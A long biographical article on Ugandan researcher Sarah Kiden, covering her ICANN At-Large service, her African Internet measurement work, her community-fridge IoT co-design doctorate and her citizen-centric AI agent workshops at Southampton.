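# Sarah Kiden: Ugandan researcher in the Internet of Things, AI ethics and Internet governance

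## How did Sarah Kiden move from university IT in Uganda into Internet governance and research?

Sarah Kiden is a Ugandan technologist and design researcher. She ran computer systems at a Ugandan university, represented African Internet users at the organisation that coordinates domain names, and later did doctoral research on connected devices for communities. She now works on responsible AI at the University of Southampton in England.

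Kiden came to Internet governance early in her career, while she was still a university administrator. Internet governance is how governments, companies, engineers and civil society make shared rules, standards and policies for the Internet. No single authority runs the Internet, so much of this work is negotiation between these groups in meetings, mailing lists and working groups. Her work on the Internet of Things (IoT) and co-design was mostly part of her doctorate. The IoT consists of everyday objects with sensors, software and a network connection, such as a doorbell with a camera or a water meter that sends readings automatically. Co-design means designing a technology together with the people who will use it or be affected by it.

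### Degrees, university systems and a national research network

Kiden earned a BSc in Information Technology at Uganda Christian University and an MSc in Information Systems at Uganda Martyrs University, and was an exchange student at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada. These details come from *Kiden Sarah (Ms), Christian University, Uganda*, an undated biography on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations forum for Internet policy. When it was written, she was Web and E-Learning Administrator at Uganda Christian University. The biography must date from before about March 2016, because an early version of her entry on ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia of the domain-name world, already listed her as the university's Head of Systems and cited her LinkedIn page as it stood that month.

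The forum biography also credits her as one of the main people behind the university's policy and strategy for information and communication technology (ICT). People usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably her own view of her role. Still, it means she was helping to write the university's rules for technology while her job title was about websites and online courses.

She was studying the subject too. She held certificates in Internet governance, in ICT policy and strategic planning, and in advanced infrastructure from DiploFoundation, a non-profit organisation that teaches diplomacy and digital policy. According to ICANNWiki's *Sarah Kiden*, DiploFoundation was her way into Internet governance. (The current text of that entry dates from about early 2023: it still has her in an ICANN post that she left in May of that year, and it carries an illustration from an ICANN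 meeting held in March.)

As Head of Systems, she led the university's systems team. eLearning Africa's speaker page *Sarah Kiden* indicates that she held the post until she took up a research fellowship in 2017. The page sits under a banner for a June 2026 conference in Accra, but its text dates from 2018, so it doesn't show her present job. The biography says she "recently completed" a fellowship that ended in 2018, and her session has the code ELA-18. The page also gives her affiliation as Uganda Christian University, so she may have kept some tie to the university after the fellowship.

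While working at the university, she also worked with the Research and Education Network for Uganda (RENU). Many countries have similar networks that connect universities and laboratories to each other and to the wider Internet. RENU started in 2006 to meet the connectivity needs of universities and research organisations. It now also serves health facilities and schools, according to RENU's *Connection*. It is a non-profit organisation that belongs to its members. RENU's *About Us* describes its purpose as supplying fast Internet and other ICT services at prices that research and teaching institutions can afford.

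Kiden trained network and systems engineers in campus network design, network monitoring and system security, according to ICANNWiki. A fast Internet connection helps a university little if its campus network is badly built. Campus network design concerns how to lay out cables, switches and routers so that, for example, a fault in one building does not cut off the rest. Monitoring means running software that tracks traffic and failures, so that staff learn of a fault before users complain.

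How central Kiden was to RENU is less clear. According to ICANNWiki, she contributed to its training initiatives. Northumbria University's *Sarah Kiden*, an undated profile from her doctoral years, lists her as a member of RENU's core engineering team who coordinated training for universities and research institutions. The profile is not very reliable, because its text breaks off mid-sentence and resumes with what looks like another researcher's project. Her involvement in training is safe to accept, since both sources mention it.

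### From a first meeting in Durban to ALAC

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the Internet's system of domain names and addresses. It decides, for example, which new endings may follow the dot in a web address. It holds several numbered public meetings a year, in different cities. Kiden first attended one in July 2013, ICANN 47 in Durban. In 2014 she attended ICANN 50 in London and then, in October, ICANN 51 in Los Angeles as an ICANN Fellow, one of the newcomers ICANN supports so that they can learn how it works. She has also credited NextGen, a similar scheme for students, with bringing her into ICANN.

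Kiden took part in ICANN through At-Large, the part of the organisation that represents individual Internet users. Governments, domain-name sellers and network operators are represented separately. At-Large has roughly one regional body per continent, including the African Regional At-Large Organisation (AFRALO), and a central committee above them, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC).

Kiden joined AFRALO's leadership in 2016 as its secretariat, an elected office. She served two terms, from 2016 to 2018 and from 2018 to 2020, according to a declaration of interests she revised on 8 May 2020 (Kiden (2020), in *At-Large Statement of Interest (SOI) Form*). Colleagues on the regional mailing list supported her for the second term, and one wrote that "She deserves to continue" (*AFRI-Discuss Digest, Vol 138, Issue 56* (2018)).

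In a candidate's statement of 9 May 2020, Kiden wrote that she had helped produce two volumes of the AFRALO newsletter, organised joint meetings with the wider African community at ICANN, and helped organise a general assembly (Kiden (2020), in *Call for Nominations for the 2020 ALAC, RALO and ALAC Delegates*). She also listed serving on the Africa Strategy Working Group in 2018 and on groups that dealt with the budget, AFRALO's operating rules and a review of At-Large itself. At ICANN66 and ICANN67, according to the statement, she was At-Large's mentor for new fellows, in the programme that had brought her in. She wrote the statement to support her candidacy, but other records confirm parts of it. For example, the AFRALO newsletter published before the Montreal meeting of late 2019 lists her as managing editor.

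The statement supported her candidacy for ALAC. AFRALO's rules, reproduced in ICANN's *2025 AFRALO Regional Selections* (2025), limit officers to two consecutive two-year terms. If the same limit applied in 2020, she could not have stayed on as secretariat, and moving to ALAC was the obvious way to remain involved. Ramanou Biaou, who nominated her, pointed to her mentoring and wrote that many of the fellows had since become active in the community.

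The 2020 call for nominations set Kiden's first ALAC term to run from the end of that year's annual general meeting, when new members took their seats on 22 October 2020, to the end of the 2022 meeting. She then began a second term, which was due to end at the 2024 meeting. On 16 May 2023, after a little over two and a half years on the committee, she told the regional list that she was stepping down (Kiden (2023)).

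In the same message she described AFRALO's growth since 2016, from about 50 member organisations and no individual members to 68 organisations and more than 15 individual members by 2023. By then, over 40 people joined each monthly call. She credited the community with this growth. Her personal effect can't be separated out, because the figures cover seven years and the work of several officers.

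### How a Ugandan chapter's view reaches the ICANN board

Between 2020 and 2023 Kiden also represented the Uganda chapter of the Internet Society, a global membership organisation that promotes an open Internet. The chapter received its charter in June 1998 and became active again in 2011, according to ICANN's *Internet Society (ISOC) Uganda Chapter*. The chapter's route to ICANN's board has several stages, and Kiden worked at most of them.

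1. ICANN accredits the chapter as an At-Large Structure, meaning a local organisation of Internet users with a recognised place in the system. The chapter names someone to speak for it.
2. That person takes the chapter's concerns to AFRALO, through its mailing list, its monthly calls and its sessions at ICANN meetings. AFRALO's members may turn a shared concern into a written statement. Some of these statements are joint ones with AfrICANN, the wider African community at ICANN.
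3. On questions that affect users everywhere, members from all the regions discuss ICANN's proposals in the Consolidated Policy Working Group and draft a common At-Large position. AFRALO's members have access to this group as one of the channels for policy advice in ICANN's *African Regional At-Large Organisation (AFRALO)*.
4. ALAC decides whether to adopt the draft and sends it on as formal advice to the board. Africa has three members on the committee. The region picks two of them, and ICANN's Nominating Committee picks the third, as the current list in ICANN's *AFRALO Regional Officers* shows.

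The board has to consider the advice but can decide against it. At-Large also has a slower kind of influence, because it sends delegates to the Nominating Committee, which chooses board members.

If the Ugandan chapter wants something from ICANN, it must first persuade people from dozens of other African organisations, and then people from the other regions. The board receives a text in ALAC's name, and a reader could rarely tell which parts came from Uganda. Unusually, Kiden worked at both ends of this process for most of 2020 to 2023, as the chapter's representative and as one of Africa's members on ALAC.

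Kiden is listed as "Sarah T. Kiden" on the drafting team of at least one AFRALO text, an undated community statement by Boseko, Mamattah and colleagues that names at least 18 people. Among other things, the statement calls for closer monitoring of how data are used, through digital watermarking (hidden marks that make a file traceable) and checks on the movement of data across the network. Two other members, Hadia Elminiawi and Daniel Nanghaka, did the writing. The proposal is therefore the group's, and it would be wrong to quote it as Kiden's own view on data policy.

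During her years as representative, the chapter also brought information from ICANN to Uganda through "readouts", sessions that report on an ICANN meeting to people who were not there. Between June and September 2021 it ran a series of webinars on Universal Acceptance, the principle that software should handle every valid domain name and email address, including those in non-Latin scripts. The series opened with the case for a multilingual Internet and ended with technical sessions on configuring email systems and on whether programming languages such as Java were ready for Universal Acceptance. ICANN's record lists the chapter as the organiser of these events and does not include individual organisers.

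### The Ford-Mozilla fellowship and African Internet measurements

Kiden did all of this ICANN work as a volunteer, alongside a job. Her job changed in September 2017, when Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, chose her as one of that year's Open Web Fellows.

The programme placed people with technical skills in civil society organisations for ten months, where they worked on research and projects of their own. It covered privacy, security and net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Earlier fellows had helped to build open-source software for whistle-blowers and had analysed data on discriminatory policing, according to Mozilla (2017). The programme also aimed to raise public understanding of Internet policy, according to Creative Commons' *CC Will Host 2018-19 Ford-Mozilla Open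 Web Fellow* (2018). Mozilla chose 11 fellows from more than 300 applications according to its main announcement, or from "close to 300" according to a second post that month (Mozilla (2017)).

As a 2017 fellow, Kiden went to Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute in Cape Town, where she joined work on Internet measurements. According to ICANNWiki, her topics were broadband performance, peering between networks, and the behaviour of users in Africa. Other fellows that year went to Human Rights Watch, the Citizen Lab and the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

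Broadband performance has two main components. Throughput is the amount of data a connection carries per second, which is what providers advertise. Latency is the time a small packet takes to reach its destination and return, measured in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second. A connection can have high throughput and still feel slow if the user has to wait for a distant computer to respond to every click.

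A lack of peering largely explains why latency in Africa has been high. The Internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, most of them owned by companies. When two networks peer, they connect directly to exchange traffic meant for each other's customers, often at a shared facility called an Internet exchange point and often without charge. Otherwise, they have to pay larger networks to carry the traffic between them. If those larger networks connect only in Europe, an email from one side of Kampala to the other may travel through London, which delays the email and means the provider pays for international capacity to deliver a local message.

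Kiden presented part of this work on 6 May 2018 at a training day that was part of the Africa Internet Summit, to the kind of audience she had taught at RENU. The agenda of the *AIS'18 Internet Measurements Workshop* (2018) lists her as speaking for Research ICT Africa on broadband performance in Uganda, in a session of example studies. In the afternoon the participants practised with RIPE Atlas, a measurement system that relies on small probes volunteers plug into their own networks, and perfSONAR, a toolkit that research and education networks use to find where data slow down or go missing.

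The agenda gives the topic of her talk but no results. Two days later, on 8 May, Research ICT Africa published *Internet performance in Africa* (2018), a presentation for the summit on throughput, latency and content hosting. It may have drawn on her measurements, but the institute does not name a speaker in its listing, so the presentation cannot be attributed to her on that basis. ICANNWiki also cites a repository for the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data.

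The available figures on the problem come from people around Kiden. Amreesh Phokeer of AFRINIC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in Africa, measured the delay between African networks and the "upstream" providers that carry their traffic onward. *Dissecting the African Internet* gives Phokeer's figures as 203 ms when the provider was in the same group of African countries, 243 ms when it was in another African group and 268 ms when it was overseas. Even the shortest delay was surprisingly long, at about three quarters of the delay to an overseas provider. Phokeer concluded that communication between African networks relied heavily on intercontinental links.

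A fuller study, which Kiden did not co-author, came out of Research ICT Africa after her fellowship. In *Internet development in Africa*, Calandro, Chavula and Phokeer examined where African news websites are physically hosted and how long readers wait for them. Over five days, they ran traceroutes from probes in African countries to about 1,100 local news sites and obtained 19,299 usable measurements. A traceroute lists each router that a packet passes through and times the round trip to each.

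About 85% of the sites were hosted outside the country they served, mostly in the United States and Europe. The typical (median) round trip was about 50 ms for a site hosted at home and between 100 and 300 ms for one hosted abroad. But in some countries the sites hosted at home were slower, which complicates the argument for bringing websites home. In Ghana the median was 205 ms for sites hosted at home and 127 ms for sites abroad, and in Morocco it was 152 ms against 68 ms.

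Calandro and colleagues attributed this to a lack of peering. Traffic from one probe in Ghana to a Ghanaian government website went through South Africa, Britain and South Africa again, taking 380 ms. Local hosting had made delays worse in Ghana because the local networks did not connect to each other. In South Africa, by contrast, fewer than half of news sites were hosted in the country, but median delays were almost equal, at 22 ms for sites hosted at home and 25 ms for those abroad. Large hosting companies keep copies of foreign sites on servers in Cape Town and Johannesburg, so readers' requests seldom leave the country. The researchers urged governments to encourage peering and to invest in exchange points as well as data centres.

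That study also looked at user behaviour, the remaining topic on Kiden's list, using the institute's 2017 household surveys in seven countries. Cost was the most common barrier to using the Internet in all seven, named by about 52% of respondents in Ghana and 45% in Kenya. Kiden's talk was about broadband in Uganda, which these results did not include.

The routing problem continued after the fellowship ended. In *A Call to Arms*, Wurah, Anya and Benson (2025) found that African traffic still passed through Europe after decades of investment, and they argued for a permanent observatory to measure it.

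Kiden's next post, like her Ford-Mozilla fellowship, involved Mozilla. Research ICT Africa had hosted that ten-month fellowship in 2017 and 2018, which dealt with network performance. By May 2020 she was a Marie Curie Research Fellow, a post under a European Union scheme for training researchers, and gave the University of Dundee and the Mozilla Foundation as her employers. The post was for her doctorate on the IoT, in the programme Open Design of Trusted Things (OpenDoTT). The Northumbria profile calls her a "Mozilla Foundation Fellow" without specifying which post it means. *Sarah Kiden*, a Research ICT Africa biography from about 2020, distinguishes the two and adds that she had by then returned to the institute for another fellowship, on gender and AI.

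## What did her doctoral research on the Internet of Things examine?

Kiden's doctoral research examined how community groups might use connected devices and how to design devices that such groups could trust. Most of it centred on one shared refrigerator for surplus food in Dundee, Scotland. She spent the first year learning how the fridge worked and who kept it going, and the second working on a prototype with a much smaller group.

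### Five doctorates on trust in connected devices

Kiden was one of five doctoral researchers in OpenDoTT, a programme that Mozilla and the University of Dundee announced in October 2018. Mozilla (2018) planned to begin recruiting late that year for a July 2019 start. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme funded the programme with £1,356,667, according to the University of Dundee's *Open Design of Trusted Things*. The University of Southampton lists Kiden's fellowship under 2019.

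OpenDoTT was an industrial doctorate, so its researchers trained with an outside organisation as well as at a university. Mozilla was the main outside partner. Felipe Fonseca, another of the five researchers, moved to Dundee in 2019 and later to Berlin to work at the Mozilla Foundation. Fonseca writes in *OpenDOTT* that the academic side of the programme moved from Dundee to Northumbria University, in Newcastle, in June 2020. This is why Kiden's biographies name two universities for a single fellowship.

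The European Commission paid for the programme partly because it was concerned about a trend towards closed consumer products that work on a single platform, according to *Doctoral training for trusted IoT products and services* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of the research it funds. For example, if a doorbell camera works only with its maker's app, the owner can do little if the maker changes what it does with the recordings or closes the service. The programme's final report on CORDIS, *Open Design of Trusted Things*, adds that many smart devices collect and share data in opaque or misleading ways, and that the technology had developed faster than public debate about it.

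Each OpenDoTT researcher took a different topic, and Kiden's was "Communities and Neighbourhoods". OpenDoTT's page *Team* lists the other four as wearable devices, smart homes, smart cities and a trust mark, a label for IoT products. Consent is harder to arrange in a community than with a wearable device. A person can decide whether to put on a fitness band, but a sensor on a shared refrigerator records everyone who opens the door, even if nobody asked for their consent.

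The training followed a set order, which her fieldwork roughly matched. The first year covered design research, with interviews and early concepts. In the second, the researchers built prototypes from open hardware, meaning electronics whose designs anyone may study, copy and change. In the third, they examined their own designs from a legal and policy perspective.

Her descriptions of the topic changed over the same period. While she was still at Dundee, a speaker biography, Creative Dundee's *PKN26 Sarah Kiden*, described it as the impact of technology and the Internet on grassroots communities and neighbourhoods. By January 2021 the aim was to explore whether the IoT could help communities create and sustain their own technology and "other publicly shared objects". Her current biography, Responsible AI UK's *Dr. Sarah Kiden*, describes the topic as how to shape IoT ideas into trustworthy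 and responsible technologies when working with grassroots communities. The January 2021 wording fits her first study better, because it left open whether connected devices had anything to offer these groups, while the current wording implies that there will be a device to make trustworthy.

### A year with the Dundee West End Community Fridge

A community fridge is a refrigerator where people leave surplus food for others to take. Jo, Xie and colleagues write in *Infrastructuring Community Fridges for Food Commoning* that many appeared on pavements in the United States from 2020, when the pandemic left more people short of food than government programmes could help.

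Volunteers run the Dundee fridge indoors at the Gate Church. They collect unsold food from six to eight local supermarkets between 8 and 11 in the morning, then open to the public until 2 in the afternoon, according to The Courier's *Dundee community fridge*. Residents can donate too, but fruit and vegetables must be whole and dried food must still be in its packet. In the fridge's first two years, 80 volunteers gave more than 3,600 hours, or about 35 hours a week, according to The Courier's *Dundee community fridge reveals astonishing carbon saving effort*. The project's main purposes include cutting food waste and helping people who need food.

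Running the fridge is fairly complicated, though the appliance itself is very ordinary, so it was a reasonable place to ask what a connected device could add. *OpenDoTT Current IoT Practices Dataset* (Kiden, 2021) describes her methods. She volunteered at the fridge, observed the work, and shadowed volunteers and staff. She also interviewed 26 people, 18 of them in the UK, either in person, by phone or over Zoom. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that she brought a list of topics but let the conversation move beyond it.

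Combining the methods makes sense for this question because people who do a job every week often don't mention the routine parts in an interview, but an observer can notice them. Volunteering probably also made her less of a stranger. The drawback is that someone who helps to run a project may come to see it as its organisers do.

She had also prepared probes, which in design research are small kits with things like diaries, cards or disposable cameras that participants keep for a while and use to record parts of their lives on their own. She never used them because of pandemic restrictions, and the pandemic also interrupted some of the other activities. The probes might have brought in people who visit a food project briefly and would not sit down for an interview.

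She found participants through a sign-up form, direct approaches, recommendations, posts on Twitter and LinkedIn, and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. These methods are normal for a small study, but they favour people who are online and well connected. It is also unclear how many of the 26 took food from the fridge and how many organised it or worked for similar projects, and the two groups could easily want different things from a sensor on the door.

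Kiden published the interview transcripts and notes, along with photographs, recruitment materials and the unused probes. This lets other researchers check how she interpreted the interviews, which is unusual for a study of this kind.

### What she told an ICANN audience

On 7 December 2020, less than two months after she joined ALAC, Kiden spoke at an ICANN webinar on the IoT and the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Her slides, Kiden (2020), in *Co-designing IoT with Communities*, list nine "emerging themes" from the fridge research:

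- "Ubuntu", which she glosses as a sense of belonging
- community building
- social inclusion, exclusion and "the unseen"
- ecological stewardship
- low and high technology
- health
- leadership, partnerships, funding and support
- efficiency, with "room for growth"
- privacy and security

Only two or three of these themes are directly about technology. Most concern whether people feel they belong, who gets left out and who pays. Kiden put Ubuntu, a southern African idea often explained as being a person through other people, at the top of a list drawn mainly from a Scottish case. Her slides presented work in progress and gave the themes only as headings, without quotations or counts of how many people raised each one. They show what she thought important after a year or so, but they are weak evidence of what the participants cared about most.

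Her next step was to develop concepts with open hardware and test them against five questions from Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*: is it safe, how open is it, who is welcome, who can succeed, and who controls it?

To apply these questions to a made-up example, suppose the volunteers fitted a sensor that logged each opening of the door, and a website showed whether there was food inside, so donors would know when to bring more. The log could also reveal when a particular person comes for food, so it would matter who could read it (safety). People without smartphones might arrive to find the food already taken by others who had checked the website (welcome). If nobody at the church could repair the sensor, it would stay broken (success). If it worked only through the manufacturer's service, the volunteers would lose it when the manufacturer withdrew that service (control and openness).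 The sensor could still be a good idea, but an engineer who had asked only how to measure the stock of food would miss most of these problems.

Kiden did show one device, the Prayer Companion, near the start of her slides and again at the end. Designers at Goldsmiths, University of London, not Kiden, made it for a community of cloistered nuns in York. It is a small object with a narrow display that scrolls news headlines and short statements of feeling from strangers' blogs. The nuns could glance at it in passing and pray about what they read. It has no app or account to manage, and the designers fitted it to a way of life in which a television or laptop in the corridor would have been out of place.

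On her last slide about the Prayer Companion, Kiden paired the device with a 1991 quotation from the computer scientist Mark Weiser, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." Weiser meant that the best tools blend into daily life until people stop noticing them. This idea suits the Prayer Companion, but it is harder to reconcile with her concern for privacy, because people can hardly object to a sensor they have stopped noticing. Kiden doesn't discuss this tension in the slides.

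Kiden gave an audience concerned with domain names several reasons to care about small community projects. Billions of new devices were coming, and local makers and activists would produce some of them, as well as large companies. Community networks, which residents build and run, were growing, and cheaper ways to connect were appearing. Many of the newcomers would not be security experts, and she added that "we should not require them to be!"

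That last point matters most for ICANN, because badly secured devices can damage the DNS for everybody. In October 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and home routers to flood Dyn, a company that answered DNS queries for many large websites, and Twitter and other sites became unreachable for hours. Kiden's remark suggests looking to manufacturers, toolkit makers and network operators, who could make a volunteer's home-made sensor safe by default, rather than expecting owners to secure their devices better. She did not say in the slides which of them should do it or who should pay.

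### The prototype and the second study

The second study returned to the Dundee fridge for continuity. *OpenDoTT Deployment Dataset* (Kiden, 2022) describes how she combined a prototype with a field visit and supplemented these with storyboards and a Miro board. A storyboard is a sequence of drawings that shows someone using a device in a particular situation. Miro is an online whiteboard where several people can post notes and pictures at once. Both let people respond to an idea before anyone has built a finished product, when changes cost less.

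Online recruitment brought in few people, so Kiden organised a five-day visit where people could take part in person. Seven people, all in the UK, eventually contributed through interviews and workshops, two of which were virtual. Some of them may also have taken part in the first study, so the two studies may have had fewer than 33 participants in total.

Kiden's description of the dataset mentions photographs of the prototypes but does not explain what the prototypes did. They probably used open hardware, since that was the programme's theme for the second year. According to CORDIS, one of the partners, Officine Innesto, developed custom hardware kits for the five researchers during lockdown. There are no published results on whether a prototype saved the volunteers time, reduced waste or changed who used the fridge. With seven participants and a five-day visit, the study could hardly have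 measured such effects. It was better suited to finding out early whether an idea was confusing or unwelcome.

Few community members came forward until the researcher travelled to them. This difficulty with recruitment matters because a project in which communities design technology depends on their members giving up their time.

The main publication from the fridge work is *Before the Tech Bit* (2023), which Kiden wrote with Strohmayer and Joyce Yee, her supervisor. The paper reflects on working with the fridge and concludes that digital projects must take a community's priorities seriously, and that any technology they introduce should be locally relevant and answer a real priority of the grassroots organisation. It appeared in the companion proceedings of a conference on technology and group work, a type of volume that usually holds shorter or earlier-stage papers.

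Few people would dispute either conclusion, but they are hard to apply when priorities conflict. For instance, a funder might want figures on how many people the fridge serves, while the people who collect food would prefer not to be counted. If the volunteers' main worry is funding or finding a driver for the morning collection, they may need very little new technology, and a researcher on an IoT programme has to be willing to reach that answer.

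### How far the findings travel

Kiden's Dundee research is good evidence about one volunteer project in one Scottish city. It can show in detail how such a project works and which problems a designer is likely to overlook, but not how common those problems are or whether a device that suited the Gate Church would suit a group in Kampala. Small samples are normal in this field. *A new framework for trust in the Internet of Things* (Primlani, 2024), another OpenDoTT thesis, used interviews and co-creation sessions with nine participants. Studies of this size can suggest ideas for others to test, but they can't support estimates for a wider population.

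In her first study, Kiden also interviewed people from five organisations outside Scotland for context. Her slides list them as the People's Fridge (a community fridge in Brixton, London), Hubbub in London, UnshelteredTV in California, Kijiji Yeetu in Nairobi and the Zuri Foundation in Limpopo, South Africa. Eight of the study's 26 interviewees were outside the UK, but neither the slides nor the dataset's description breaks the interviewees down by country or reports the African interviews separately. The second study had no participants outside the UK.

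She was aware of the problem. One of her slides is headed "Context (One size does not fit all)", and she listed contrasting IoT deployments among her research interests. Her earlier work on African networks gives a reason for caution, because a device that needs a constant connection to a distant server is harder to run where data are expensive and traffic takes long detours. Judging by her public material, though, the comparison between Scottish and African communities remained a plan. Her practice of spending time with a group before proposing a device is more likely to transfer than the rest of the research, but it too would need a trial elsewhere.

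On 31 August 2021, Kiden co-hosted an online OpenDoTT Studio session on localisation and internationalisation with Solana Larsen, the editor of Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*. Localisation means changing a product for a particular group of users, and internationalisation is the earlier work that makes those changes possible. OpenDoTT's summary compares internationalisation to a universal plug adaptor, which lets a traveller ignore the wiring of each country. Firefox had more than 10,000 pieces of interface text to translate. Co-design with a community starts earlier than either process, before anyone has decided what the product is.

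That March she was also a "Wrangler" of the Sustainability Space at MozFest, Mozilla's annual festival, which was virtual that year. Wranglers lead and curate part of the programme, and her part was the sessions on making the Internet and data processing greener. OpenDoTT expected at least 3,000 people and more than 500 sessions over the festival's two weeks.

### The thesis

When the programme closed at the end of 2022, all five researchers were still completing their theses. According to CORDIS, Kiden explored community-based IoT from a grassroots perspective and argued that communities should be able to make more informed decisions about what IoT designs imply for them. Northumbria awarded Primlani's doctorate in July 2024. Kiden has evidently finished hers too, because CCAIS, her research group at Southampton, uses the title "Dr" and describes her as a postdoctoral researcher in its profile,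 *Dr Sarah Kiden*. There appears to be no public record of her thesis, so its title, date and final argument are unknown. She called the research "Co-designing the Internet of Things with Communities" in her first dataset, but the thesis may have a different title.

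## What does she do at the University of Southampton, and what has her AI research found?

Kiden is a research fellow at the University of Southampton, where she works on two programmes, Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) and Responsible AI UK (RAI UK). She had that title on a university staff list in March 2026, and no later source shows a change. CCAIS calls her a postdoctoral researcher, which is probably another name for the same post.

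CCAIS studies AI that ordinary citizens can trust. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public body, funds it through a Turing AI Fellowship. Much of its work concerns AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. According to CCAIS's *Blue Sky Paper* (2023), citizens should control their own data and have agents that represent them. That leaves some hard problems, such as how an agent learns a person's preferences and how anyone audits its actions.

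RAI UK is a national network of researchers who study how to develop AI that benefits people and society. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that includes EPSRC, funds it. On 29 October 2025 Kiden gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose chair introduced her as RAI UK's human rights lead. She was also first author, with seven co-authors, of the written submission underlying that evidence, according to the network's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

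Her profile at the University of Southampton lists her as a finalist for a Vice Chancellor's Award in 2024, without naming the work concerned.

### Imagining a personal AI agent in 2035

In the study AI Otherwise, Kiden and her colleagues asked people outside the field what they would want from a personal AI agent. They set out to learn how people envision agents they could trust, what characteristics they expect a trustworthy agent to have, and which values designers should take into account.

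The first two workshops took place in Southampton, on 5 December 2024 with eight participants and on 15 January 2025 with six. The participants included students, legal experts, priests, journalists and retirees, according to *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026). Each workshop opened with a short introduction to AI and agents, including good and bad examples, so that everyone started from roughly the same understanding.

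Participants then built a model of an agent from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and scrap paper. They described who would use it, for what, in what setting and with what technology. Finally, they completed two stories set in 2035, in which the participant wakes up to find that the agent has done something "extraordinary" in one and something "awful" in the other.

The order of these steps is useful because participants who have just made an agent for a particular person have to imagine how it would fail that person, while someone simply asked "what worries you about AI?" may repeat whatever was in the news that week. The first story opening also makes sceptics think about benefits, and the second makes enthusiasts think about failure.

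*AI Otherwise*, the study's design workbook from CCAIS, lists 15 artefacts, eight from the first workshop and seven from the second. Schneiders and colleagues count 14, which would be one per participant. One participant designed an assistant for carers after one grandparent became a full-time carer for the other. It would clean, lock and unlock the front door, change television channels and make phone calls. It would also tell the rest of the household that everything was fine at home. Trust is difficult here because a message that reassures a relative also reports on the person receiving care. The participant presented this function as a benefit, and the workbook does not record whether anyone objected.

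Another participant imagined two disabled friends who live in remote places and can no longer travel. Their agent would let them share a virtual skiing holiday in Switzerland, at a resort they had both visited when younger. Its designer insisted that it "must not look like anything human" and made it cute and unthreatening. Others wanted their agents to look human. One gave a home assistant a human shape, arguing that a human-shaped robot can get into places that other robots can't.

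A third artefact, a personal assistant, would manage its owner's diet, shopping, cooking, meditation and forest walks. In its maker's awful story, the agent glitches and "instead of taking out the trash, it would cook the trash". The joke describes a real kind of failure, in which a system that controls many parts of someone's life confuses one task with another. Such a mistake can do more damage when the owner has handed over more of their life to the system.

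In *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Kiden told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that participants' concerns about 2035 were the ones people already have, and she named data protection and responsibility. The workbook supports her point about data protection. One participant, who wanted an agent to do housekeeping and filter scam calls, said the most important question was "How will the company treat our data?" and asked how it would store the data safely. The workbook has much less on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. It prints participants' descriptions of their agents but few of the completed stories, so Kiden's oral summary is the main evidence that responsibility concerned them.

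She did not report how many people raised each concern, and with 14 participants such counts would mean little. The group has not yet published a full analysis of the stories. A web page by team member Zhang (2024), in *AI Otherwise Workshop*, mentions reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers look for recurring ideas in the material and examine how their own outlook affects what they find.

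A later workshop took the artefacts to 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations. They worked in five groups, each with the workbook and two or three of the models. The groups placed each agent on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 to show when they thought it could be built and deployed. They also discussed whether it would work, how to improve it and what it would need from government, industry and existing infrastructure. Schneiders and colleagues don't report where the groups placed the agents, so the experts' view of what is feasible remains unknown.

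The project page for *AI Otherwise* lists the two events above, a session in London in January 2025 and a workshop in Southampton in May. The 43 people could have attended either of the last two, though the paper's numbering suggests it was the London session. The page also lists three invited talks on the study: at the Royal Society in London in January 2025, to a responsible AI group in Southampton in May, and at a UK AI conference in London in June. It does not name the speakers, but Kiden probably gave at least some of the talks, since she is listed first on the team.

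### The objection to co-design

Kiden told the committee that some participants questioned the exercise itself. They said that researchers were always running co-creation activities, but large technology companies did the deploying, so "what was the point of participating in co-creation?" To her credit, she reported this to Parliament even though co-design has been her main method since her doctoral fieldwork in Dundee.

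She replied that governments can compel companies, and gave the European Union's rule on phone chargers as an example. Apple had long used its own Lightning connector and resisted a change, but it switched after the EU required phones sold there to use USB-C.

The example shows that a very large company will redesign a product to keep access to a large market, but it is less helpful on the other parts of the objection. USB-C was unusually easy to require because there was already an agreed standard and anyone can check compliance by looking at the phone. Even so, the European Commission began pressing for a common charger in 2009, and the law passed only in 2022. There is no equivalent standard for an agent that handles data responsibly, and an inspector could not tell whether an agent does so by looking at the device.

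The participants also complained about their own lack of influence. The charger rule came from legislators and officials, not from a workshop like theirs. If the government has to compel companies to act, the participants need some way to influence what it requires, and Kiden's example doesn't provide one. The workshop with officials and industry experts was a step in that direction, but there is no sign yet that it has changed any rule or product.

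The researchers who organised the event that hosted the 2026 paper share the participants' doubt. They write in *participate ai* that participatory work often relies on small community methods that have no effect on commercial AI systems operating worldwide.

Schneiders and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to make a project look legitimate. They acknowledge that having new participants in each workshop brought in more views but meant that the people who built the agents never heard the experts discuss them. They ask how participants can benefit beyond an Amazon voucher, and suggest involving the same people from the first idea through to possible implementation. They also say that a team mostly from a computer science department can't introduce AI to the public neutrally. These criticisms are sensible, but involving the same people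 for longer would not by itself give them any power over a company's decisions.

### Controlling a home in everyday language

Kiden also belongs to a seven-person team working on an alternative smart-home assistant, which would address some of the worry about data by keeping it in the home. The project continues her interest in the IoT, although its methods come from computer science. Kiden is the named author of an August 2025 web entry on the project, and CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric AI for Resilient IoT Systems (CAIR)* explains how the assistant works.

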